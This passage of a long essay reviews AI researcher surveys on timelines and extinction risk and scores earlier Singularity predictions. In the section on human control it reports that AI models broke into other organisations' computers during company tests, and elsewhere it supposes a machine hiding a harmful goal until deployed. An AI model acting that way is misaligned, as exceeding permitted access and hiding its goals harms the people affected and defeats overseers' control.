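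According to a summary by the website RealKM, the researchers considered explosive progress after that point possible but improbable. They expected a good outcome on the whole, and the median probability they gave an extremely bad one, such as human extinction, was 5 percent. Among Edge's contributors, Dietterich, who described an intelligence explosion step by step but thought people could prevent one, was probably closer to ordinary opinion in his field than Yudkowsky or Kosko. Russell's concern was not eccentric, since at least half of the respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5 percent or more.

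RealKM also reports that Asian researchers expected human-level machines much sooner than North American researchers did. An editor who invites people he knows could easily miss a difference like that.

### The surveys of 2024 to 2026

AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times, with nearly identical questions. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. The survey received 2,052 replies (10 percent), and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

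The estimated date for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2047 in the 2023 survey to 2042, but the largest shift came between 2022 and 2023. The median probability that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, had risen from 5 to 10 percent in a year. About a quarter of respondents put it at 25 percent or more.

The researchers disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. More of them were substantially or extremely concerned about false information, such as deepfakes (83 percent), than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46 percent), which is closer to the worry Good's argument raises.

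The Forecasting Research Institute instead returns to a standing panel of experts with new questions, many of which have answers that anyone can check. For its 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, will supply the answer. The median expert said 2030. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2028, and the public said 2037.

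For the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a committee of experts writes a joint report every five years on a fixed list of questions. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarises this year's edition, in which the committee says that AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging. A joint report is more considered than a tick-box answer, but it doesn't show how many members had doubts.

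A small October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews included the question closest to Good's idea. Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews asked them when AI would be capable of recursive self-improvement with little human involvement. About 26 percent said it already is, 21 percent expected it within two years, 35 percent expected it in 3 to 25 years, and 3 percent said it would never happen. Even if Cybernews had drawn names at random, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

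*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) seems to describe the same poll. It reports that more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, compared with the 34 percent who preferred a slower pace in December 2024. Opinion may have changed between those dates, but we can't tell from these figures because the question and the sample also changed.

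### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts asks about human-level machines in two ways. It asks when high-level machine intelligence, which is defined by tasks, will be possible, and when "full automation of labor" will be, meaning that for any occupation somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Because an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the 2024 survey, the date for occupations was 2098, which was 56 years after the date for tasks.

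Earlier surveys also found a gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. In 2016 the forecasts were 45 years away for tasks and 120 for occupations, and in 2023 the dates were 2047 and 2116. The gap can't come from asking more cautious people about occupations, because AI Impacts assigns its questions at random. Perhaps people who read "occupation" think of a judge or a nanny whom nobody wants to replace, although the definition covers only what machines could do. Portfolio says that AI Impacts itself is unsure why the gap is so large. Changing "tasks" to "occupations" moves the forecast by almost three times the 19 years that eight years of rapid progress in AI moved the forecast for tasks.

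The way researchers combine the answers can also affect the results. In AI Impacts' surveys, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst has to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. Such choices can make a large difference. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, for example, the median year for a 50 percent chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late dates pulled the mean upwards.

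Estimates of the probability of disaster depend at least as much on how the question is asked. AI Impacts uses three versions of its extinction question. One is general, one is limited to the next hundred years, and one covers only disasters that result from people being unable to control AI. The medians in 2023 were similar, at 5 or 10 percent for each version. In research that AI Impacts discusses, Ezra Karger and colleagues used a different format. They first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The resulting probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than under the usual wording.

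AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means 0.0001 percent would enter 0 or 1 in the usual form, not 5. That is a fair point about the typical answer, but it doesn't show which format reveals what people really believe, or whether they had a definite belief before they were asked.

Readers can also mistake one survey question for another. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 that said researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the 5 percent is for extinction alone. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a similar-sounding figure from a different question. More than 270 experts assembled by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10 percent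 chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. Here "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a disaster could qualify without causing human extinction or disempowerment.

Even survey organisers can misreport what they asked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that its average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the post that presented the panel, objected that this misreported the question. The institute had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 of every 100 colleagues to call it rapid. The institute later corrected its report.

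An open question such as Brockman's doesn't show how likely people consider an outcome they leave out. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. This is compatible with the median of 10 percent in AI Impacts' survey, since a person can take an unlikely disaster seriously and still worry more about deepfakes. Together, the two surveys suggest that many of Edge's contributors who never mentioned an intelligence explosion might have given it a substantial probability if Brockman had asked.

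### Who replies, and what they know

A survey with a low response rate can misrepresent the group it was sent to by a wide margin. In the 2024 survey, 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question put the risk at 10 percent or more. That is about 760 people, or 4 percent of everyone AI Impacts wrote to. The replies alone can't rule out that everyone who didn't answer would have put the risk below 10 percent, or that they all would have put it at 10 percent or more.

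Neither extreme is likely, and AI Impacts' 2023 survey offers some good evidence of this. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered any question, 95 percent continued to the end, so few can have left in disgust when extinction came up. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer on extinction was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents, so that number can't have come from people who took part because they already feared AI.

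This deals very well with one kind of bias, but it gives less information about people like Dreyfus, who think the exercise is foolish and delete the email. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 used it, and 2 gave as their reason that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

Selection also begins before anyone sends an invitation, because people who think AI is pointless or wicked seldom make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio cites, 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The experts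 may be more hopeful because they know more, or because hopeful people are more likely to become experts. The leading companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on, so the people who build the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented.

Even with a perfect response rate, a survey would show only what AI researchers believe. Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made, citing a study by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of famous past predictions. Platt had teased Vinge about much the same habit in the 1990s. Müller and Bostrom's overall median, 2040, fits the pattern closely, since it was 27 years away when they finished collecting answers.

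AI Impacts' results fit less well with the idea that respondents just keep predicting the same comfortable distance. The predicted date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Respondents were reacting to something, presumably systems such as ChatGPT, though they could have overreacted or still be reacting too slowly.

The answers also vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed 1,321 answers to the general extinction question from 2023. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16 percent. If the facts about AI settled the matter, people who know roughly the same facts shouldn't disagree this much. But agreement wouldn't prove much either. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged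 only from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating their training data, which includes published polls of experts.

Training neural networks gives researchers little practice in predicting when events decades away will happen, and it takes a long time to find out whether such forecasts were right. Expertise does seem to help over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts did better than superforecasters, though both groups underestimated the progress. This is a modest reason to trust AI researchers' forecasts about next year, but a much weaker reason to trust the 2042 date.

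### Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni objected to Bostrom's use of surveys and published one of his own. He asked only when we would achieve superintelligence, and 67.5 percent of respondents chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

Russell, one of Etzioni's respondents, had chosen "more than 25 years" and was very worried. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who also worked on Grace's 2016 survey, replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They said that Etzioni had not asked respondents about a threat, and that climate change is also dangerous on a scale of decades. They added that the same answers could have supported the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent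 AI is inevitable.

They were right about the main point, since predicting a date isn't the same as giving an opinion about danger. Bostrom thought the experts in his survey had put too little probability on late dates, and he wrote *Superintelligence* anyway. But "inevitable" also overstates the case, because someone who picks the likeliest of a few periods may still think superintelligence might never come.

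Dafoe and Russell then wrote that more than half of the most cited authors who replied to Müller and Bostrom saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This is much better evidence about fear than the answers to Etzioni's question, but only 29 of the 100 authors replied, and "on balance bad" includes many outcomes that would not threaten humanity's existence.

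Much of the quarrel came from the answer "more than 25 years", which covers both 26 years and 500. Researchers also couldn't show how unsure they were. One who saw a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would probably have ticked the same box as one who saw a 1 percent chance, though the first would have far more reason to start work on safety. Müller and Bostrom's method of asking for years at three levels of probability would have distinguished the two. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that scientists should judge claims about the risk by data.

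### What a percentage leaves out

Despite their faults, only surveys can give a reasonable estimate of how common a view is. The Edge essays couldn't have shown that the typical machine-learning researcher then gave an extremely bad outcome about a 5 percent chance. But we can't tell from that number what the researcher feared. Dennett feared that people would trust machines that don't understand what they are doing, and Russell feared that capable machines would pursue badly chosen goals. Both might have answered 5 percent in a survey, although better value alignment would do little about Dennett's problem. We have to read their essays to find out what would change their minds.

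The same is true of a 2026 canvass by Palisade Research, a non-profit, which published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found them through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that absurdly high. The median answer to a somewhat broader question in AI Impacts' survey was 10 percent. Nanda stays at his company because he thinks his work there directly reduces the risk. Another interviewee, Jeffrey Ladish, left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

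## How have the predictions fared, and who has changed their mind?

More than eighteen years after Spectrum's report and almost twelve after Edge's essays, events have settled a few of the predictions. Most are still open, and some will always be open because of their wording.

### Which claims can anyone check?

Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came after 2030, so his forecast could come true at any time but can't fail for about another four years. Hofstadter doubted that a Singularity would come in the next couple of centuries, which could be proved wrong at any time but can't be confirmed until about 2200. Pinker's answer amounted to "never", which could be proved wrong but can't be confirmed at any date. The answer in Hofstadter's box, "Someday in the distant future", could come true but has no deadline by which it could fail.

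| Claim | What would settle it | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge: a Singularity between 2005 and 2030 | Its arrival, or the end of 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2030 | Its arrival, or the deadline | Open |
| DeepMind's founders: human-level AI needs a generation of work | Its arrival, or roughly 2040 | Open |
| Hofstadter: probably no Singularity for a couple of centuries | Its arrival, or about 2200 | Open |
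| Pinker: no Singularity | Only its arrival | Open, and nothing can confirm it |
| Horgan, giving the enthusiasts' case: supercomputers will pass ten quadrillion operations a second within a decade | A fast enough machine | True since 2011, when Japan's K computer did it |
| Good: a machine better than people at designing machines would start an intelligence explosion | Building such a machine | Nobody has built one |

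The Singularity has not come yet, which is some evidence against predictions that it would come by 2030. Suppose that in June 2008 someone was sure it would come by the end of 2030 and thought every month equally likely. About 81 percent of that period has passed, so they would have given only a 19 percent chance to seeing no Singularity by October 2026. Hofstadter expected to see none by then, so this outcome is about five times as likely on his view as on theirs. But someone who believes in accelerating progress would probably have put most of the chance in the last few years of that period, so the wait is hardly evidence against their view.

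In 1993 Vinge said the sign of failure would be hardware progress beginning to level off in the early 2000s. That sign did not appear on time. By 2010 Vinge reported that supercomputers had reached petaflops, a quadrillion operations a second, and still seemed to be on the roboticist Hans Moravec's hardware schedule. This doesn't show that neurons are as simple as most people at Vinge's 1992 workshop thought, because hardware could have kept improving even if neurons were more complex.

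Good's argument and Dietterich's four steps are about what would follow if somebody built a certain kind of machine, so the lack of an intelligence explosion so far is not evidence for or against them.

Other claims are too vague to check, including Brooks's 2008 claim that the Singularity would be "a period, not an event." Brooks later made the same complaint about his opponents. In an essay on mistaken predictions, Brooks (2017) argued that when people imagine a technology far beyond anything we understand, they lose sight of its limits, and claims about it become as hard to refute as claims about magic. He imagined showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. After seeing it play music and display his own annotated *Principia*, Newton might suppose that it would work forever, as a prism does, or that it could turn lead into gold. This is a fair criticism of anyone who answers every objection by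 saying that a superintelligence would be clever enough to overcome it, but it doesn't apply to Dietterich, who listed what the machine would have to do.

### The picture test

In 2008 Koch and Tononi wrote that no program came close to describing a scene as well as a person can, and called image understanding one of the great unsolved problems of AI. Today anyone can ask a general-purpose AI model what is happening in a photograph. For an ordinary scene like their liquor-store robbery, it will usually give the gist, list the objects and explain why the second man has his hands up. This is not a formal pass, because Koch and Tononi wanted a machine that a judge couldn't tell from a person on any scene. But models now routinely infer events and their causes from the objects in a scene, which seemed far off in 2008.

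They gave no date for the test, so we can't say they missed a deadline. They correctly predicted that programs would very soon label thousands of common objects. They also had some idea of what might work. The programs that succeeded are layered networks like Poggio's vision systems, trained on far more examples. But they seem to have misjudged how much else a machine would need. They expected it to need something like an evolved, mammal-like design, and thought that "a sufficiently conscious machine" would not mistake a child with a toy pistol for a robber.

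Even if that is true, a machine that avoids the mistake is not necessarily conscious. In a later column, *Testing for Consciousness in Machines*, Koch still expected a machine with highly integrated information to perceive a scene consciously. But he ended by promising readers the surprising results of a nearly identical test, which psychologists had used to find out how far the unconscious mind can solve such problems. The better it can solve them, the weaker a good description is as evidence of conscious experience, in people as well as in machines.

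Koch's opinion of ordinary computers changed much more. In his 2008 sidebar, which Ross included in *The Singularity*, he thought that machines built from classical, nonquantum gates would probably be enough to emulate what brains do, "including consciousness". By the mid-2010s he and Tononi believed the opposite. In *Consciousness* (2014), they presented integrated information theory as a way to calculate whether a particular set of mechanisms is conscious, and of what. Murray Shanahan explained in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that, on their view, a digital simulation of a human brain would experience nothing, even if it were accurate down to every neuron and synapse. Each transistor's next state depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine, so a digital computer would have a very low Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, whatever program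 it was running.

They did not rule out conscious machines altogether. In Spectrum's June 2017 issue, which the Engineering Ethics Blog (2017) quotes, they wrote that a neuromorphic machine (one with hardware modelled on nerve cells) would have a right to its own life and well-being if it were highly conscious.

Koch put the current position most bluntly in an interview, Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* (2024). He said there is "no Turing test for consciousness", because consciousness depends on the physical structure of the chip, not on what the program does. A computer can simulate a rainstorm without anything getting wet. He expected large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to do everything we can do "very soon", and probably faster and better, but said they would never be conscious. In his view, a mouse has experiences and a vastly more intelligent language model has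 none. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) also separate intelligence from consciousness in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, which both men co-wrote. They think artificial general intelligence is within reach, and ask whether a computer that could do all we do would experience anything.

Koch and Tononi had reached their new position by 2015, when programs could caption a simple photograph but not much more, so the dates don't suggest that they abandoned their test because machines had begun to do well at it. The new position also follows from the theory they already held in 2008, which the test didn't fit well.

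If behaviour isn't evidence of consciousness, somebody has to measure Φ, which Tononi said in 2008 is possible only for very simple systems. In 2023, 124 scientists signed a letter calling his theory pseudoscience, partly because they said nobody could test it. Koch replied that 14 laboratories had tested it against a rival theory, and that two of three experiments had favoured the back of the brain over the front, as the theory predicts. But experiments on where consciousness arises in the brain don't show whether a chip can be conscious.

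Other specialists disagree with him. According to Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, Chalmers argued in 2023 for about 25 percent confidence that AI would be conscious within a decade, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that it already is. Zorpette told Spectrum's readers that every version of the Singularity centres on a conscious machine, but one of his authors now expects machines to overtake us without being conscious.

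### Brooks's four children

Years later, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, Brooks still thought children's abilities were the right targets. His 2008 list is the easiest part of either collection to check, and his yearly reports supply much of the evidence. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviews forecasts he made on 1 January 2018, which he has promised to review every year until 2050.

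Programs have largely matched a 2-year-old at recognizing objects in photographs. Brooks recalls that deep learning "unexpectedly crushed" many other approaches to computer vision. A current model can usually tell that an odd-looking object in a photograph is a shoe. A toddler can also spot a shoe under a bed while walking around the room. A household robot would need that ability too, and a model that succeeds with photographs won't necessarily have it.

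Machines have progressed most with language. In 2008 Brooks asked for a program that could cope with accents, noise and unfinished sentences. By the start of 2023 he was writing that ChatGPT and similar models, though inconsistent, went well beyond old comparisons such as the Turing test. He now complains that a model can't update its memory beyond the text it is working with. In 2018 he thought a conversational agent with long-term context might be in use by 2025, which he admits was too optimistic. But long-term context is a harder requirement than the one he set in 2008, which chatbots with speech input come close to meeting.

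Robot hands are nowhere near as dexterous as a 6-year-old's. Suction grippers have become much better at picking things out of a jumbled pile, but Brooks sees no improvement in forty years in the jointed hands that people deploy. The makers of humanoid robots mostly show a slow pinch grip. Brooks has seen no video of a robot hand handling several small objects at once, or picking up things it can't see, which is the pocket task he described in 2008. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic" next to human hands beyond 2036. Later in 2026, his *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* still listed as open the prediction that dexterous hands will be generally available sometime between 2030 and 2040.

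The social understanding of an 8-year-old is the hardest to judge. A language model will answer Brooks's question about the chocolate if someone types it in, but psychologists have commonly used versions of that puzzle for decades, so the model may be repeating a familiar answer. Nobody has shown a robot that watches a family in a kitchen and keeps track of what each person knows. In 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2050 no robot would understand the existence of humans even as well as a 6-year-old does, and he hasn't changed that date.

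The list has held up better than Brooks's suggestion that higher intelligence rests on such abilities. In his 2017 essay he proposed a test of a more advanced ability, writing that no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. By January 2026 he was praising the "rapid evolution" of coding assistants and the real progress they had made in a narrow field. Machines became useful to programmers before any of them could tie a shoelace, so Good's series doesn't seem to require a machine that first acquires a child's abilities.

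### Old algorithms and faster computers

Kosko's claim that the advance came from hardware has held up fairly well. In his January 2026 review, Brooks traces the main parts of today's systems back decades. Researchers had developed the type of artificial neuron they use by 1960. In 1979, Kunihiko Fukushima described networks that recognise a shape anywhere in an image, and a series of researchers worked out backpropagation between about 1970 and 1982. The results suddenly became impressive after thirty more years of slow work, with networks of around a dozen layers instead of two or three.

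But large language models also depend on the transformer, which is newer than Kosko's essay. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced it in June 2017, and Brooks calls this the key paper behind the models. A transformer is a network that calculates how strongly each word in a passage bears on the others. Without it, faster computers might have produced much less impressive chatbots. Kosko was right about the learning method, but he assumed too quickly that nothing else would matter.

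In the 2015 Edge collection, Gershenfeld thought that AI was near the bend in its S-shaped curve, while DeepMind's founders expected it to remain a wonderful time to work in AI for years. The founders were right, at least about the next decade, though Gershenfeld may still be right that there is a bend.

Hofstadter's hardware forecast shows how hard it is to score a prediction. In 2008 he gave Moore's Law "20 more years." Jürgen Schmidhuber, a Swiss-based AI researcher, wrote in 2017 that the law, which he stated as a doubling of transistors on a chip every 18 months, had recently broken. But he added that computing was still getting ten times cheaper every five years, as it had since the 1940s. A doubling every 18 months is also about a tenfold increase every five years, so the two trends differ only in what they measure. Hofstadter's forecast had therefore failed if we count transistors,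 but was still on course if we go by the price of computing.

Knowing when computers will match the brain's processing power doesn't help much either. Horgan reported a figure of 10¹⁶ operations a second, and nothing special happened when a supercomputer passed it in 2011. In 2017 Bostrom gave a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for the cortex. Schmidhuber thought ten billion brains together probably manage no more than 10³⁰, which is at most 10²⁰ each. At his rate of computing progress, going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ takes twenty years.

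### Spectrum asks again

In June 2017, IEEE Spectrum asked ten technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain and whether they had qualms about it. Four of them had also appeared in the 2008 report.

| | Around 2008 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Brain emulation is the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century | Within a century or so with emulation, two to four centuries without it |
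| Bostrom | Less than a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by 2033 | Human-level AI in a small number of decades is credible, with great uncertainty both ways |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI by 2030 | By 2029 |
| Brooks | Artificial general intelligence might take 10 years or 100, and probably won't come before 2030 | Well over 100 years, maybe many hundreds |

Three of them had hardly changed their views. Brooks had become far more pessimistic, but he had also replaced "as capable as the brain" with "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", a much higher standard. He added that machines might match dogs in 50 to 100 years. In an essay that September, he went further and suggested that people might not be clever enough to build a general intelligence at all. Crowder later quoted his date and Kurzweil's, which were centuries apart, without naming either man.

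Hanson made the date depend on the method, and he expected emulation to be much quicker than every other approach. Yet by 2017 researchers had still not emulated even the brain they know best, the roundworm's. Brooks reported in an essay that year that hundreds of people had spent thirty years on its 302 neurons, and that the OpenWorm project, by its own account, was not yet halfway to simulating the animal from the bottom up. Most of the striking progress since then has come from language models, which do not emulate brains. Hanson could still be right, since no machine yet has everything a brain has, but so far emulation seems to be the slower approach.

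In June 2017, Gary Marcus thought machines would need another 20 to 50 years, until at least 2037, to read, comprehend and reason about new situations as fluently as people. He wrote that existing techniques weren't strong enough but that more powerful ones would come eventually. The transformer paper came out that same month, but Marcus has not concluded that transformers were the techniques needed. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he forecast that there would be no artificial general intelligence in 2026 or 2027, and that domestic humanoid robots would be "all demo and very little product".

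How worried the respondents were did not depend on the dates they predicted. Hanson expected a very long wait but said that anyone without qualms about so large a change wasn't paying attention. Brooks, who expected an even longer wait, saw no point in "qualming" without facts about a world more than a century away. Bostrom worried about what he called scalable control, which means making sure an AI keeps behaving as intended however intelligent it becomes. Kurzweil, as he had for years, wanted people to stay safe by merging with AI.

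Rothblatt, the transhumanist, was unworried because she thought people would select for friendly machines, just as they refuse to buy bad cars. But buyers can select only for what they can see, and a machine with a harmful goal might behave well before it is sold.

Brooks's one optimistic prediction, made in 2017, was that within 20 years most baby boomers would have robotic devices at home to help them stay independent. In mid-2026 he reported that nobody had solidly demonstrated a robot that could help an old person with even one task such as getting out of bed or using the toilet. He blamed a lack of funding for basic research. The deadline is still eleven years away, and simpler devices might count, but robots that give physical help are proving harder to build than he hoped.

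### Hofstadter and others who changed their minds

Hofstadter has changed his mind the most. In a 2023 interview, after systems such as ChatGPT appeared, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he feared AI would soon surpass humanity.

Hofstadter changed his mind about when thinking machines would arrive, but not about whether their arrival would be a good thing. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) quotes an interview from the month of Spectrum's report. In it, he said that he preferred a world where computers are "still very very stupid" and that Kurzweil's ideas, if they came true, would certainly mean the end of human life. He could hold that opinion without much anxiety while he expected the machines to be centuries away.

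His reversal is good evidence that language models surprised someone who had studied thinking for his whole career, but weaker evidence that his new view is correct. The models showed that fluent language requires less than he had supposed. He may still have been right in 2008 that other parts of intelligence are far more complex than the enthusiasts think.

Vinge kept his dates for the Singularity, but in his 2010 notes he preferred to compare it to the Cambrian explosion rather than the rise of humans. A great variety of complex life appeared in the Cambrian explosion, about half a billion years ago, and he thought the coming era might bring as much change in decades as that period did in millions of years. This is a gentler picture than the takeoff within hours he had described for Spectrum in 2008. He also hoped that machines would keep humans as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster.

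Brooks has changed his mind less than one might expect. In January 2026 he asked himself whether he had seen language models coming, and answered "No and yes." He had predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would come from work already published. He was right, but he had no idea what it would be, and he says he was lucky with the year.

A list of people who changed their minds can't show which way most of the contributors have moved. Hofstadter's despair made news because he was a famous sceptic, but people who still think what they thought in 2008 are rarely interviewed about it. Moore died in 2023 and Vinge in 2024, so we can't ask them about the latest systems.

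### Have machines begun to improve themselves?

In 2015 Dietterich knew of no system that had given autonomy and resources to its own creations. People still make those decisions, but machines now do a good deal of the development work. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that the share of its own AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the figure needs outside confirmation.

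Anthropic also found no sustained twofold speed-up in its research. The two results are more compatible than they seem. If the 26 percent had once taken that share of the researchers' time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the speed this way, machines would have to do half of the work instantly. This is an example of Hanson's rule about parts and wholes. The calculation ignores that machines may also speed up the work that people lead, but then somebody has to check what the machines produce.

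Good's argument begins when machines are better than people at designing machines. A company in which people lead three-quarters of the research has not reached that point, so the missing speed-up does not refute him. The steep rise in six months does not confirm his argument either, because the share can't go above 100 percent and the last tasks are likely to be the hardest for machines.

What happens at 100 percent depends on how much more work each doubling of the machines' ability takes than the one before, which neither result shows. Suppose machines did all the research, and doubling their ability doubled its speed. If each doubling took one and a half times as much work as the last, and the first took twelve months, the next would take nine months, then just under seven, and infinitely many would fit into four years. (Physical limits would intervene, as they would in Solomonoff's version.)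 If each doubling took three times as much work, progress would slow down, with doublings taking twelve months, then eighteen, then twenty-seven. The dividing line is a factor of two. This is a simple form of the calculation that Tallinn wanted, and measuring only how much work machines do doesn't provide the number it needs.

### Have people kept control?

Dietterich proposed limiting a system's resources as a safeguard. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

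The models weren't designing successors, so this is not the intelligence explosion that Dietterich wanted to prevent. But he had reassured those who were worried that engineers set such limits every day. Specialists at leading companies ran these tests, and they had good reason to want the limits to hold. His remedy may still be right, but it is harder to apply than he suggested.

Brooks has come to a similar conclusion for different reasons. In 2015 he said that AI is a tool, not a threat. In his 2026 review he predicts that people will have to surround language models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", and adds that for most uses nobody has invented the mechanisms yet. His concern is that the models produce text that sounds like an answer whether or not it is true, not that machines might want to survive. When he first used ChatGPT, to adapt a program for Apple's new chips,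 it gave him detailed instructions for calling library functions that didn't exist.

The same fault bears out Dennett's warning from 2015 that people would credit machines with more understanding than they have. Brooks mentions lawyers who used language models to write briefs, and judges who used them to write opinions, in which the models invented precedents. Checking sources is part of both jobs. Dennett gave no date for his prediction, but of all the warnings in the two collections, it has probably come true most clearly.

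Brooks remains unconvinced by Russell and Yudkowsky's concern. In his 2017 essay he said we would never get a program that was clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal but didn't understand the problems it was causing people. This misses their point, because a machine could understand that people object and still have no goal that makes it care. He has a better objection to some researchers' hope of proving mathematically that an AI's goals match ours. Even large teams working for years, he said, can't prove that hackers will never breach a program of 1,000 lines. If he is even roughly right, Omohundro's provably secure software is a very long way off for systems as large as today's. Brooks was reassured that people have used horses, which are stronger than we are, for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them, but horses have never been better than people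 at planning.

### The trouble with hindsight

If the Singularity hasn't begun by 2030, Vinge's date will have been wrong, but Good's reasons for expecting it will be as strong or as weak as they were before. Many people will nevertheless take the missed date as proof that the idea was nonsense. A correct date doesn't prove the argument behind it either. Brooks was right that something big would arrive from 2023 onwards, and he would have been equally right if an entirely different technology had arrived.

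The predictions we remember are also a biased selection. People recall Pinker's domed cities and jet-packs because they are funny, and forget dull forecasts that came true, such as Horgan's figure for supercomputers. Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design, also relied on a biased record in Spectrum's 2017 canvass. He had no great fear of AI because people have greeted every advance in technology by predicting the end of society, and it has never come. But if society had ended, nobody would have been around to answer Spectrum's questions, so the record was bound to look reassuring.

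It helps if forecasters write down all their predictions in advance and report on every one, as Brooks does. He has not changed the wording of his 2018 predictions, and he marks some of them as too optimistic. But most take the form "no earlier than", so he scores a success whether the predicted event happens after the date he gave or never happens. In mid-2026 he rightly claimed success for predicting that no robot would carry parcels from a van to inside the front door before 2028. He also rightly admitted that it would take much longer than he had thought, but his score doesn't reflect that.

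Marcus also scores himself, and counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Predicting that something won't happen within a year is usually safe, so it would be more useful to compare his score with that of someone who forecast no change on all seventeen.
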